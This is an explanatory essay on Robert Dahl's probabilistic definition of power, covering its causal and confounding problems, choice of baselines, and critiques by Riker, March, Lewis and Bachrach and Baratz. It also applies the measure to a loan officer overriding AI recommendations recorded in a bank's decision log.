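# Dahl's definition of power, and whether records of AI recommendations and human overrides can measure it

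## Dahl's definition and its formula

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as a relation between two parties in which one gets the other to do something the other would not otherwise have done. He measured it by subtracting one probability from another. Earlier writers had mostly argued about who had power without explaining how to tell how much, and Dahl's article is the best-known attempt to explain this. More than half a century later, the international relations scholar David Baldwin noted in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that discussions of power still commonly open by citing it.

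Dahl starts with two street scenes. In the first, he stands on a corner and says to himself that he commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do. If he then insisted that this was his doing, most people would think him mentally ill. In the second, a policeman stands in an intersection where most traffic normally goes straight ahead. He orders the cars to turn left or right, and they turn.

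Dahl defines power by saying that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If a man on a street corner mutters an order to keep right, a policeman orders drivers to turn, and every driver does as ordered, a list of orders and results would show 100% obedience for both men. Only the policeman has power over the drivers by Dahl's definition, because American drivers would have kept right without the man on the corner, whereas most would have driven straight on without the policeman.

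Most of the difficulty in the definition comes from the word "otherwise", which refers to something that did not happen. Dahl saw that distinguishing the two scenes required distinguishing causes from mere associations, and he chose not to address the philosophy of causation.

Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, partly because "power" has no convenient verb in English. Other writers distinguish such terms. The German sociologist Max Weber, for example, treated authority as a special case of power. Dahl accepts that these distinctions matter for many purposes, but he wanted to describe the primitive notion that he thought lay behind all these terms.

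Dahl's definition does not require that B objected, that A forced anybody, or that A gained what B lost, though readers tend to add such conditions. Baldwin reviews these readings in *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015) and argues that the concept implies none of them. A driver whom the policeman sends left may find a quicker way home and be glad of it. The policeman still had power over him, because without the order the driver would have gone straight on.

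### Base, means, scope and amount

In everyday speech, one can have power over animals and objects as well as people. Dahl limits his definition to power over people because he considers relations among people a large enough subject. The parties can be individuals, groups, offices, governments or nation-states. The actor (A) is the party whose power is in question, and the respondent (B) is the party whose behavior may change.

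Dahl grants that the statement "the President has some power over Congress" is not empty, but he considers it of little use. A useful statement includes what the President draws on (the base of his power), what he does with it (the means), what Congress does in response (the scope), and how likely that response is (the amount).

The base is the President's stock of resources. When he deals with a senator, it includes the jobs he can hand out, his constitutional veto, his ability to call a White House conference, his standing with the national electorate, and his charm. Dahl calls the base inert because it changes nobody's behavior until the President uses it. The means are the ways he uses it, such as promising a job, threatening a veto, holding the conference, or warning that he will take his case to the voters. The scope is the set of responses he can affect this way, such as passing a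 bill, killing it, holding hearings, or letting a veto stand.

Dahl thought studies of resources such as tanks and money were indispensable, but only because differences in resources are likely to show up as differences in what other people do. If researchers could observe those responses more directly, they would have little reason to look at resources when comparing how powerful two people are. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin applied this argument to his own field, where scholars kept being surprised that "weak" states got their way with "strong" ones. The usual explanation was that the strong state had used its resources badly. Baldwin's alternative was that its resources didn't suit the task, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. Bombers with nuclear weapons may help to deter a nuclear attack but be no use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, the American ship that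 North Korea seized in 1968. In a campaign for mayor of New Haven, threatening the voters with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat. Money converts easily from one use to another, but Baldwin thinks no political resource comes close to doing so. A statement about someone's power therefore omits most of the information if it doesn't specify the scope.

Dahl first illustrates the amount of power with a single probability. If the President promises judgeships to five key senators, the chance that his veto survives in the Senate is 9 in 10. Dahl's definition also requires the probability that the veto survives when the President makes no promise, which Dahl adds a few lines later. If that probability is also 9 in 10, the promises made no difference to the veto's chances.

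### What has to hold before there is any power to measure

One of Dahl's conditions for any power relation is a time lag: A has to act before B responds, by however small an interval. Dahl admits that this is obvious, but it can matter in practice. In his invented XYZ Corporation, the president announces new policies and the top officials comply at once, every time. An investigator then finds that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand. Someone who looked only at what happened after the announcements would wrongly conclude that the president runs the company.

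Dahl thought that we could learn a great deal about who was running the Soviet Union from a full record of when each Soviet leader revealed his position on each issue. He thought a similar record would clear up some of the mystery around Harry Hopkins and Sherman Adams, the close aides of Presidents Roosevelt and Eisenhower. But taking a position first is not enough to show power, because a sales manager who only ever proposed what he knew the company's president already wanted would also be first.

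There also has to be some connection between A and B, or at least an opportunity for one. Dahl leaves "connection" undefined, since his interest in it is practical. A researcher who finds no channel between two parties can strike the pair off the list early and save a lot of work. Similar behavior is no substitute for a channel. James March (1955), in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*, notes that the premiers of Hungary and Romania might appear to act in step, and that this would not be sufficient evidence that either influenced the other. (Both governments took their lead from Moscow at the time.)

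The remaining condition is that A's act affects what B does. Dahl introduces this condition with the example of a student called Jones, and his measure of power follows directly from that example.

### The measure M

Dahl wants Jones to read *The Great Transformation*, Karl Polanyi's history of the market economy, over the holidays. The chance that Jones reads it is about one in a hundred, whether Dahl never mentions the book or politely asks him to read it. So Dahl has no power over Jones's holiday reading, at least not by asking politely. Dahl then threatens to fail Jones in his course unless he reads the book, and the chance rises to 99 in 100. The base of this power is Dahl's right to fail him, and the means is the threat.

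Write w for A's act and x for B's response. The amount of power, which Dahl calls M after the German word *Macht*, is then

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Dahl writes p₁ for the first probability and p₂ for the second, so M = p₁ − p₂. M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for the threat to Jones and 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 for the polite request.

The professor, the student and the book are the same in both calculations, but the results are almost as far apart as they can be. Dahl's power over Jones can therefore be measured only for a particular act and a particular response. The 0.98 also depends on Dahl's assumption, stated in passing, that nothing else relevant in Jones's surroundings has changed. If Jones's roommate had started praising Polanyi in the same week, part of the 0.98 would have been due to the roommate.

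In Dahl's other worked example, a President appeals on national television for a tax increase. The probability that the Senate votes for the increase is 0.4 with the appeal and 0.1 without it.

| | President makes the appeal | President makes no appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Senate votes to increase taxes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Senate does not | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The President's power over this vote, by this means, is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. (The lower row is what remains when one subtracts the upper row from 1, so it contains no further information.)

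This President will probably lose even after the appeal, with odds of 6 to 4 against him, yet he has a fair amount of power over the result. Dahl attaches no numbers to the street scenes, but suppose 999 drivers in 1,000 keep right whether or not the man on the corner mutters his "command". His success rate is then 99.9% and his M is zero. If every driver turns when the policeman says so, and one in ten would have turned anyway, the policeman's M is 0.9. A person can therefore get the result they called for more often than someone else does and still have a lower M.

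The subtraction also means that M can never exceed 1 − p₂, so an actor can add little when the respondent was already very likely to do x. If the Senate had been 90% certain to raise taxes before anyone went on television, even the most persuasive speech could have scored no more than 0.1. M measures what the speech changed in that situation, so judging the speaker's skill would require looking at votes where a tax increase was less likely to begin with.

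### What a zero means

If p₁ = p₂, then M = 0, and Dahl says that no power relation exists. A's act and B's response are then statistically independent, so knowing whether A acted does not help an observer predict whether B will do x. The polite request to Jones is an example, because Jones is just as likely to do the reading whether or not Dahl asks him.

When M summarizes many cases, it gives only the net effect, because probabilities are averages and changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose Dahl asks a hundred students to read the book. Five who would not have read it now do, and five who would have read it are so irritated by the request that they don't. The proportion of readers is the same as if he had said nothing, so M is zero, although ten students did something they would not otherwise have done. Values above zero can also hide opposite changes. The tax appeal's 0.3 could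 mean that the President wins the Senate's support in 30 cases out of 100 and never loses support he would otherwise have had, or that he wins it in 40 and loses it in 10.

In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, William Riker (1964) compared Dahl's measure with four others and found that they differ on whether power can be absent altogether. One of the four, by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, applies to voting bodies. It defines a member's power as the chance of being the voter who completes a winning majority, counted over every order in which the members could vote. These chances always add up to 1, so at least one member always has power.

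Riker's example is a group of three people who have equal chances to influence the outcome and no chance to influence one another. Suppose they are a committee that decides by majority. Three people can vote in six different orders, and whoever votes second completes the majority of two. Each member is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley-Shubik power of 1/3. On Dahl's measure, every member's power over every other member is zero. Both results are correct, because the Shapley-Shubik index measures power to settle the outcome, while Dahl's measure, as Riker applies it here, measures power to change what another person does.

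### Negative power

M runs from +1 to −1. It is +1 when B always does x if A acts and never does x otherwise, and −1 in the reverse case. Dahl gives an example of the reverse case in which he asks his son to stay home on Saturday morning and mow the lawn. The request inevitably sends the boy off swimming, when he would otherwise have stayed home. If x is staying home, then p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1.

Dahl concedes that people do not ordinarily call this power, but he keeps the idea and names it negative power. He thought the Legion of Decency, a Catholic body that condemned films, sometimes had negative power over moviegoers, presumably because a condemnation made a film sound worth seeing. People often said that Stalin had negative power over the American Congress when it voted on foreign aid.

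Riker calls this a spite reaction and points out that it is still a way of influencing someone. A father who knows how his son will react can get the lawn mowed by ordering him to go swimming. This works only as long as the father can predict the spite and the son does not catch on. But whether or not the father can predict it, what the son does depends on what his father says, which is not true of Jones and the polite request.

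The sign of M depends on which response the researcher calls x. Suppose x is "Congress defeats the bill" and w is "the President puts the bill in his legislative program". If bills in the program fail more often than they would have outside it, M is positive, though most people would describe the President's influence as negative. Dahl uses this case to show that A's intent is not the only criterion for choosing a direction, and states that both M and the idea of negative power are independent of that intent.

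Baldwin argues instead, in *Faces of Power*, that the key word in Dahl's sentence is "get", and that in ordinary English getting someone to do something implies a purpose. A parent who tells a son to get a haircut, for example, is not influencing him by accident. This is a reasonable reading of the sentence, but it does not apply to the measure. Dahl's remark about intent is explicit, and the lawn example, in which the father does not intend the swimming, would make no sense without it. Dahl later added the actor's wishes to the definition. Baldwin traces the change to the 1976 edition of Dahl's textbook *Modern Political Analysis*, where Dahl, responding to a book by his former student Jack Nagel, made A's preferences what leads to a change in B's behavior. The 1957 measure does not require wishes, so it can be applied to an actor that has none, provided one can compare the presence and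 absence of some act.

### Formal and operational definitions

Dahl did not expect his formula to be easy to use. He opens the article by suspecting that "power" refers to some Thing, because so many people over so many centuries have felt the need for the word. But he also suspects that a Thing with so many labels, in so many cultures, is many Things, in which case the study of power may be a bottomless swamp. He guessed that researchers would produce a variety of limited theories, each with its own definition, and that this might someday let them get around the swamp even if they never got through it.

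To manage this, he separates two kinds of definition. A formal definition, such as M, states what power is, assuming that the observer has all the observations it requires. An operational definition is the substitute measure that a researcher applies to the available data. Dahl thought a gap between the two was inevitable. To estimate the p₁ and p₂ in M, a researcher has to know what A did before B responded and have comparable cases in which A did nothing. Records of public life rarely contain either. When Dahl and two colleagues ranked United States senators by influence, they had to use each senator's recorded vote as a substitute for what he had done before the vote, because nobody had systematically recorded those earlier actions.

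The article ends with an argument between two imaginary scholars, a "conceptual" theoretician and a strict "operationalist". The theoretician says that M defines power adequately, at least in principle. The operationalist replies that "in principle" hides many practical difficulties, and that the data may not exist. The theoretician answers that the definition requires only observations we can imagine making, and that although getting them may be extremely hard, no law of nature prevents it.

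The operationalist replies that, for something like the Senate, the chance of getting enough such observations is negligible. In practice, each researcher will measure whatever the data allow, and the measures will not be comparable. The theoretician agrees with all of this. The operationalist then argues that it would be more honest to stop pretending power is a clear-cut concept like mass in physics, drop the word, and speak of Power 1, Power 2 and so on, each tied to the study that uses it.

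The theoretician replies that a concept is not defective just because it is hard to measure. Even when nobody can measure it directly, researchers can use it as a standard for judging the measures they actually employ. They may be stuck with defective measures, but they will know how those measures are defective, which may help them invent better ones.

Dahl gives the theoretician the last word, and the street examples support the theoretician's position. "Orders obeyed" is an operational measure of power that is easy to collect and compare, but the man on the corner scores as well on it as the policeman. Only someone who already has the formal definition in mind can explain why the measure is wrong. The operationalist still has a point, because a researcher can use a standard that nobody can observe to identify the kind of error in a measure, but not its size. Estimating the size requires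 at least a few cases in which both probabilities are available.

Dahl developed little of this apparatus alone. According to Baldwin, many would date the shift from intuitive to precise treatments of power to Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan's *Power and Society* (1950). Herbert Simon described his 1953 article on measuring political power as a series of footnotes to their analysis. Dahl acknowledged a particularly heavy debt to March. The two had spent a year in discussions at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and Dahl drew freely on March's unpublished writings.

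### A recommendation on the screen

Dahl's examples are Presidents, senators and students, but his terms can also describe a person who decides with the help of an AI system, such as a loan officer at a bank. A recommendation is the output of an AI system that proposes a decision to a human, who may accept or reject it. An override is a final human decision that differs from the recommendation. When the system proposes that the officer refuse a loan, she can follow the recommendation or override it by granting the loan. Her override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the system gave her a recommendation, so 6 overrides in 200 such cases make a rate of 3%.

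In Dahl's terms, the officer is the respondent, the appearance of the recommendation is the act w, and refusing the loan is the response x. The first probability in M is the chance that she refuses when the system recommends refusal. The second is the chance that she would refuse the same application if no recommendation appeared. Her unassisted decision is the one she would have made in that second case.

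Dahl confined power to relations among people, so putting a machine in A's place stretches his definition. The formula still applies, because M does not depend on what A intends. A reader who prefers to limit the definition to people can put the bank in A's place and treat the system as the bank's means of exercising power.

The bank's software keeps a decision log, a time-stamped record of recommendations, human actions and final outcomes. The log for this application shows that the recommendation to refuse appeared at 10:02, the officer granted the loan at 10:09, and the bank paid out the money the next day.

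## What the other party would otherwise have done

Dahl's definition is causal, though he tried to avoid making a causal claim. If the loan officer would not have refused the loan without the recommendation, then the recommendation affected what she did. Dahl remarked that the doubts about causation raised by the philosopher David Hume and his successors might weaken the contrast between the policeman and the man on the corner. David Lewis's *Causation As Influence* (2000) summarizes Hume as teaching that we never perceive causation, only repeated succession. To avoid such "messy epistemological problems", Dahl wrote his measure in terms of probabilities.

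A researcher who has only records will estimate the two probabilities in Dahl's M from frequencies, such as how often the Senate passed the bills a President appealed for and how often it passed other bills. These frequencies can differ for reasons unrelated to the appeals.

### An appeal that changes nothing

Suppose a President has 200 bills before Congress, 100 popular and 100 unpopular. A popular bill has a 60% chance of passing and an unpopular one has a 10% chance, whether or not he goes on television to ask for it. He likes to be seen supporting bills that pass, so he appeals for 80 of the popular bills and only 20 of the unpopular ones.

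| | Bills with an appeal | Of these, passed | Bills without an appeal | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Unpopular | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 |

The pass rates are 0.50 with an appeal and 0.20 without, so M = 0.30, the same power that Dahl gave his President over the tax vote. But here no appeal changed the outcome. The whole 0.30 comes from which bills the President chose to appeal for. A bill's popularity affects both whether he makes an appeal and whether the bill passes, which makes popularity a confounder. *Essays in Power, Freedom, and Success* defines power as the ability to force an outcome and success as getting what one wants, so this President had some success but no power.

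Confounding can also hide power that exists. Suppose an appeal raises any bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, from 60% to 80% for a popular bill and from 10% to 30% for an unpopular one. This time the President thinks that popular bills don't need his help, so he makes an appeal for 20 of them and for 80 of the unpopular ones. Of the 100 bills with an appeal, 40 pass (16 popular and 24 unpopular). Of the 100 without, 50 pass (48 popular and 2 unpopular). M is −0.10, so the President seems to have negative power, although every appeal improved a bill's chances.

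Dahl said the absence of power is equivalent to statistical independence. As a statement about frequencies, this is wrong in both directions. In the first example, passage depends statistically on the appeal even though there is no power. In the second, one could easily adjust the numbers so that M was zero while every appeal still helped.

A researcher who knew how popular each bill was could make the comparison separately for popular and unpopular bills. The difference is zero in both groups in the first example and 0.20 in both groups in the second, which is the right answer each time. This works only because popularity is the sole confounder in these invented cases. The researcher also has to measure popularity before the appeal. If appeals work by making bills popular, sorting the bills by their popularity afterwards would group a bill that the President had just rescued with bills that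 were popular all along, and the effect of the appeal would disappear from the comparison.

Dahl clearly had the causal comparison in mind. In one of his examples, the chance that two-thirds of the Democratic senators support federal aid to education is 0.6. Nothing Dahl does will change it, but it may rise to 0.8 if Lyndon Johnson, then the majority leader, works for the measure. Dahl's prose adds the condition that nothing else changes except what is "brought about by my efforts", but his formula omits it. The probability that B does x, given that A does w, describes the cases in which A did w, so it also reflects whatever led A to do w. For example, Johnson may well have worked for measures that he could see were going to pass.

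### Simon and March on influence as causation

Other political scientists of the 1950s were more willing to talk about causes. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* credits Herbert Simon's 1953 article on political power with pointing out the similarity between "power over" and causality, and traces a long tradition of causal definitions back to it. Causation has a direction, which correlation lacks. A correlation between the President's appeals and Senate votes is the same in either direction, but saying that the President influenced the Senate doesn't imply that the Senate influenced the President.

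Simon needed a way to express this direction in equations, even though equations can usually be rearranged. In his simplest example, as Riker retells it, poor growing weather leads to a small wheat crop, which leads to a higher price. One equation gives the weather, a second gives the crop in terms of the weather, and a third gives the price in terms of the crop. We can therefore work out the crop without knowing the price, but we need the crop to work out the price. The direction of causation is the order in which we can solve the equations. Influence becomes a one-way relation of the same kind if we replace the weather with the President's appeal and the crop with the Senate's vote.

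Riker objected that the price of wheat also depends on demand, which the example leaves out on the assumption that it is stable. If demand rises in the year the crop fails, anyone using these equations will attribute the whole price increase to the weather. Popularity can cause the same error in the example of the bills. A researcher who correctly judges that the appeal comes before the vote and could affect it may still badly misjudge how much it did.

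In his 1955 article, March cited Simon's work and treated measuring influence as another problem of causality. His remark about the premiers of Hungary and Romania is a warning about spurious correlation. He also noted that the direction of influence may be hard to establish. A President's announcement may itself result from something a Congressman did earlier, a complication March set aside for the moment. Some hypotheses also form what he called a closed loop, in which a chain of effects leads back to where it started. In his example, voting intentions affect how much people hear of a party's position on the economy, which affects how they see the economy, which affects how they intend to vote. Dahl's time lag helps here, since each step in the loop still has a direction if one can date it. A single survey taken at the end would not show which way the influence went.

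Riker thought that most disagreements about power were really disagreements about cause, and he distinguished two notions of cause. The first came from the philosopher Douglas Gasking, who compared causes to recipes. On this view, heat makes iron glow because you can make iron glow by heating it. The second is the one scientists often want, a complete list of the necessary and sufficient conditions for an event. Riker placed Dahl's definition mostly with the recipes, and considered recipes unfit for science because using one means assuming that everything else stays fixed. He wanted to redefine power so that it would contribute to a full explanation of outcomes.

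But a recipe is enough for Dahl's question. To find out whether an appeal changed a vote, a researcher needs to know how the vote would have gone without the appeal and with everything else the same, but doesn't need a complete theory of why senators vote as they do. Riker's complaint about fixed conditions still matters, because the researcher needs some reason to believe that conditions were the same in the cases being compared.

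### Potential outcomes

Statisticians separate the causal question from the records with a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each bill has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the President makes an appeal and Y(0) if he does not. Each outcome is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. The effect of the appeal on that bill is Y(1) − Y(0).

So there are four kinds of bill: those that pass only with an appeal (an effect of 1), those that pass only without one (−1), those that pass either way (0), and those that fail either way (0). *Illustrating Causal Models*, a textbook chapter that presents well-known political science arguments as diagrams and equations, sorts cases into types the same way.

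Nobody ever observes the effect of a President's appeal on a single bill. If the bill passes after the appeal, the record doesn't show whether it would have passed anyway. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Repeating the vote doesn't solve it, because the senators remember the first vote. Dahl's 0.98 for Jones has the same problem. Jones spends the holiday either under threat or not, and we would see only whether he read *The Great Transformation* in that one case. Dahl could state the probabilities for both cases only because Jones was a made-up example.

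With many bills, one can at least define an average:

causal M = average of Y(1) over all the bills − average of Y(0) over all the bills

The frequencies give something else:

observed M = average of Y(1) over the bills with an appeal − average of Y(0) over the bills without one

The two are equal when the bills with an appeal and the bills without one would have passed at the same rate if treated the same way. Otherwise, the observed figure is the average effect on the bills that got an appeal, plus the difference between how often those bills would have passed without one and how often the other bills did pass. In the first example this is 0 + (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.30. In the second it is 0.20 + (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.10.

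To read the observed difference as causal, a researcher therefore has to assume no confounding, at least within the groups being compared. The textbook chapter illustrates this with Paul Pierson's account of why governments cut, or failed to cut, their welfare states after 1980. Anyone who diagrams Pierson's argument without a confounder assumes that conservatives were no more likely to come to power in places where the policy agenda would respond to them. The chapter calls such assumptions strong. Choosing the bills by lot would make the assumption of no confounding unnecessary, as would randomizing whether a loan officer sees a recommendation.

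The comparison needs bills of each kind both with and without an appeal. If the President appealed for every popular bill and no unpopular one, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the appeal from the effect of popularity. The appeals also have to be roughly alike. If some are prime-time speeches and others are remarks to a reporter, the average mixes the two, and a President deciding whether to give a speech can't learn much from it.

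The notation also requires that appeals for one bill do not affect what happens to another. A President who is on television every week will lose his audience, so his fiftieth appeal may have less effect than his first. Similarly, a loan officer who has read forty recommendations in a morning may still be influenced by them when she decides the next application, even if she is shown no recommendation for it.

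If all this holds, the researcher knows the average effect of an appeal, but not whether an appeal changed the outcome for any particular bill. Even if appeals raise the pass rate by 0.20, perhaps most of the bills that passed after an appeal would have passed without one.

### Two sufficient pressures

Even if we knew exactly what would have happened, "would not otherwise do" can give strange results. Suppose a senator would vote no if nobody threatened him, but his party leader threatens to take away his committee seat unless he votes yes, and his largest donor threatens to stop giving unless he does. Either threat alone would be enough to make him vote yes.

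| | Donor says nothing | Donor threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Leader says nothing | Votes no | Votes yes |
| Leader threatens | Votes yes | Votes yes |

A leader and a donor each threaten a legislator to make him vote yes, and he does. He would have voted the same way if only one of them had threatened him, so by Dahl's definition neither had any power over this vote, although together they decided it.

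The table at least shows where the zero comes from. The leader's M is 1 if the donor says nothing and 0 if the donor threatens. If the donor threatens in half of all such cases, whatever the leader does, the leader's average M is 0.5. A donor who becomes more active therefore lowers the leader's M even if the leader doesn't change. This is awkward if one thinks of power as a property of the leader, but reasonable for a lobbyist who wants to know whether the leader's help would make a difference once the donor has called.

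M also can't divide credit for an outcome among its causes. The leader and the donor each score 0 for this vote, although their joint effect is 1. Separate scores can also add up to more than the joint effect. In Pierson's argument, as *Illustrating Causal Models* sets it out, a government cuts welfare only if cuts are on the agenda and it has some way of avoiding the blame. Where both conditions hold, removing either would prevent the cuts, so each scores 1 and the total is 2.

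Other definitions can avoid a zero in the senator's case. According to Riker, March measured influence in a 1957 paper by how far someone's choice restricts the possible outcomes. The leader's threat leaves only one possible outcome whatever the donor does, and the donor's threat does the same whatever the leader does, so by this measure they are equally influential. Balzer (1992) based a formal theory of power on partial causation, under which both could count as having power. Dahl's measure gives a zero here because it covers only what one party's act added to everything else that was going on.

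### A backup who never had to act

In a version without the donor, the leader calls the senator on Monday and persuades him to vote yes on Wednesday. If the leader had not called, his deputy would have called on Tuesday and persuaded the senator instead. The senator would have voted yes without the leader's call, so the leader's M is again zero.

This zero is harder to accept, because only one person put pressure on the senator. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis calls an event like the leader's call a preempting cause and one like the deputy's call a preempted alternative, or backup. He thinks it is very clear that the preempting cause is the one that caused the effect, and he objects to the simplest counterfactual analysis because it gives the wrong answer.

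Lewis's solution was to consider changes in how the cause happened, as well as whether it happened. *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation* (Jovanovic, 2025) quotes his revised definition, under which one event influences another if a substantial range of slightly different versions of the first would have led to versions of the second that were not all the same. Someone who throws a rock, for example, could have thrown it a little harder, later, or at another angle. If the leader had called on Monday evening instead of Monday morning, or had asked for a speech as well as a vote, the senator would have made up his mind later or done something more. Changing the wording of the deputy's call would have made no difference, because the deputy never called.

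Jovanovic's counterexamples are in the style of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose best-known cases have someone standing by to intervene if a person begins to decide differently. Such cases might cause trouble for Lewis's test. If the deputy were listening in on the leader's call and made up for every departure from the script, nothing the leader changed would affect what the senator did, and the test would miss the leader too.

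Lewis's definition also doesn't supply a number to replace M. A simpler solution for Dahl's purposes is to state whether the comparison lets the backup act. The leader's M is 0 if the deputy is free to call, and 1 if we assume the deputy stays silent. The 0 is the right figure for someone who wants to know whether the vote depended on the leader, and the 1 is right for someone who wants to know whether his calls persuade people. A loan officer who stops a mistaken refusal has the same two scores if her supervisor would otherwise have stopped it an hour later.

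### What counts as not acting

Suppose a bank's system recommends refusal for 100 similar applications, and the loan officer refuses 70 of them. The system could instead have recommended approval or made no recommendation, and the number she would have refused may differ between those two cases.

| What happens instead of the recommendation to refuse | Refusals out of 100 | M |
|---|---|---|
| The box on her screen stays empty | 30 | 0.40 |
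| The box contains the message "no recommendation available" | 45 | 0.25 |
| The bank has never had such a system | 55 | 0.15 |

These numbers are invented, but such differences could easily arise. Suppose the box normally stays empty when an application has no warning signs. The officer has learned this, so she takes an empty box as a good sign and approves the application. The neutral message gives her no such hint. If the bank had never bought the system, she would have kept reading every file line by line and found more to worry about. The same officer's 70 refusals after the same recommendation therefore give an M of 0.40, 0.25 or 0.15, depending on which alternative we compare them with.

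Another disadvantage of using silence as the baseline is that an actor who is present but silent may still affect people. That effect is part of both probabilities, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl's requirement of a positive act excluded influence through anticipated reactions, where B adjusts to what B expects A to want. Using A's absence as the baseline would include such influence. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom *Power and luck* quotes, compared outcomes with what they would have been "in the absence of his intervention", which could mean either that the actor is silent or that he isn't there.

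Dahl himself faced this choice of baseline when he studied the Senate. A senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. Suppose the Senate passes 80% of the bills he works for, 40% of those he works against and 50% of those he ignores. Compared with doing nothing, his support adds 0.30 to the probability of passage and his opposition subtracts 0.10. Dahl proposed adding the two effects, which gives 0.40, the difference between working for a bill and working against it. The passage rate for ignored bills cancels out of this sum, which is useful because roll calls don't identify those bills, so the available data largely determined the baseline.

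The choice among the loan officer's three baselines depends on the decision the measurement is meant to inform, not on any fact about her. A bank deciding whether to show a recommendation on a particular kind of application should probably use the neutral message as the baseline, while a regulator deciding whether banks should have such systems at all needs the comparison with a bank that has none. Anyone who reports an M of 0.40 therefore has to say what the recommendation was compared with.

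### Why keep a target that nobody can observe

According to *Interpersonal Power*, the difficulties of the causal approach had led March to conclude by 1966 that the concept of power was superfluous. Riker admitted that his first impulse was to banish the word, but he settled for asking anyone defining power to state the theory of cause behind their definition.

Dahl's theoretician valued the definition as a standard for finding the defects in cruder measures. With the causal version, researchers can sometimes also work out how large the error could be. If they followed the operationalist and called the difference in pass rates Power 1 instead of power, the President whose appeals had no effect would have a Power 1 of 0.30. That figure would be correct by definition, so researchers would have no reason to find out which bills were popular.

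A researcher who wants the causal M can put bounds on it without knowing the bills' popularity. Of the 100 bills with an appeal, 50 passed. Of the 100 without one, anywhere from none to all might have passed if the President had made an appeal for them. So if he had made an appeal for all 200 bills, between 50 and 150 would have passed, or 25% to 75%. Similarly, 20 of the bills without an appeal passed, and anywhere from none to all of the 100 with an appeal might have passed without it. So if he had made no appeals, between 20 and 120 would have passed, or 10% to 60%. The average effect of an appeal therefore lies between 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35 and 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65.

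This very wide range is all that the pooled records can establish without further assumptions. Anyone who wants a narrower range has to add assumptions or data and state what they are. If appeals never cause a bill to fail, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.65. If the researcher also finds out how popular each bill was beforehand, and assumes that among equally popular bills the President's choice was unrelated to their chances of passing without an appeal, the estimate is 0. A critic might reply that the President has good private information and picks the unpopular bills that are more likely to pass than they appear. The critic and the researcher could then look for evidence about how the President chooses bills.

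## Whether power can be seen only in open disagreement

Open disputes appealed to political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s who were trying to find out who ran American cities, because in a dispute we seem to know what would have happened without one of the parties. Suppose a mayor wants a highway, the neighborhood in its path doesn't, and the city builds it. Nobody observed what would have happened without the mayor, so we use what the neighborhood wanted as a substitute.

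Participants in the debate that followed often confused the claim that having power consists in winning conflicts with the claim that researchers can observe power only in conflicts. Someone can accept the second claim and reject the first. For example, a doctor who can detect an infection only in patients with a fever need not think that the infection is the fever.

Dahl's 1957 definition doesn't mention B's preferences, so it doesn't require A to win a conflict with B. Some of his critics did require conflict. According to Bachrach and Baratz's *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), A has power over B only if they are in conflict over values or a course of action and B complies for fear of losing something he values more than what he would gain by refusing.

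Bachrach and Baratz give the example of an armed sentry who orders an approaching man in uniform to halt or be shot. The man halts, but only because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. Bachrach and Baratz conclude that the sentry exercised no power, since the two men were not in conflict and the soldier would have halted for an unarmed sentry too.

Dahl's measure gives a different result. If the soldier would have kept walking without the order, the M of the order is 1. The M of the gun is 0, because he would have obeyed without it. Bachrach and Baratz are right that the gun made no difference, but the order changed what the soldier did. They call this relation authority and treat it as the opposite of power, whereas Dahl would count it as one more way of getting someone to do something.

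### Dahl's test for a ruling elite

A year later, Dahl did require conflict, but only for testing claims that a small group rules. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had argued that a small group of businessmen ran Atlanta, and C. Wright Mills had argued that a "power elite" of corporate, political and military leaders made the big national decisions. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), Dahl complained that claims of this kind can be put in a form that is almost impossible to disprove. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them. If the hidden leaders don't rule either, the believer can say that another group stands behind them, and so on.

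Dahl wanted a test that the claim could fail. He defined a ruling elite as a minority whose preferences regularly prevail when people differ over key political issues, and who don't owe this merely to democratic rules. He thought a researcher could strictly test for such an elite only if:

1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of key political decisions in which the elite's preferences run counter to those of any other likely group that might be suggested.
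3. In those cases, the elite's preferences regularly prevail.

Anyone who claims that a group rules has to name its members in advance, so they can't add new ones each time the group loses. Requiring a fair sample of decisions prevents them from proving the claim with one famous victory. Dahl did not say how often a group must win to prevail "regularly", so a group that wins 40 of 50 such decisions might or might not count. He found it astounding that neither Mills nor Hunter had seriously tried to examine a range of specific cases.

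This test requires conflict because of how it defines a ruling elite, and that definition is stricter than Dahl's definition of power. Suppose a group of bankers gets its way in 45 of 100 disputes and would have got its way in 10 if it had done nothing. The bankers' M is 0.35, so they have considerable power, but they fail the test because they lose more often than they win. We can conclude that a group that fails the test doesn't rule, but not how much power it has.

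### Counting successes in New Haven

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied democracy in New Haven. Nearly every adult there could vote, but in 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the city's assessed property. Dahl wanted to know whether people with such advantages also made the decisions.

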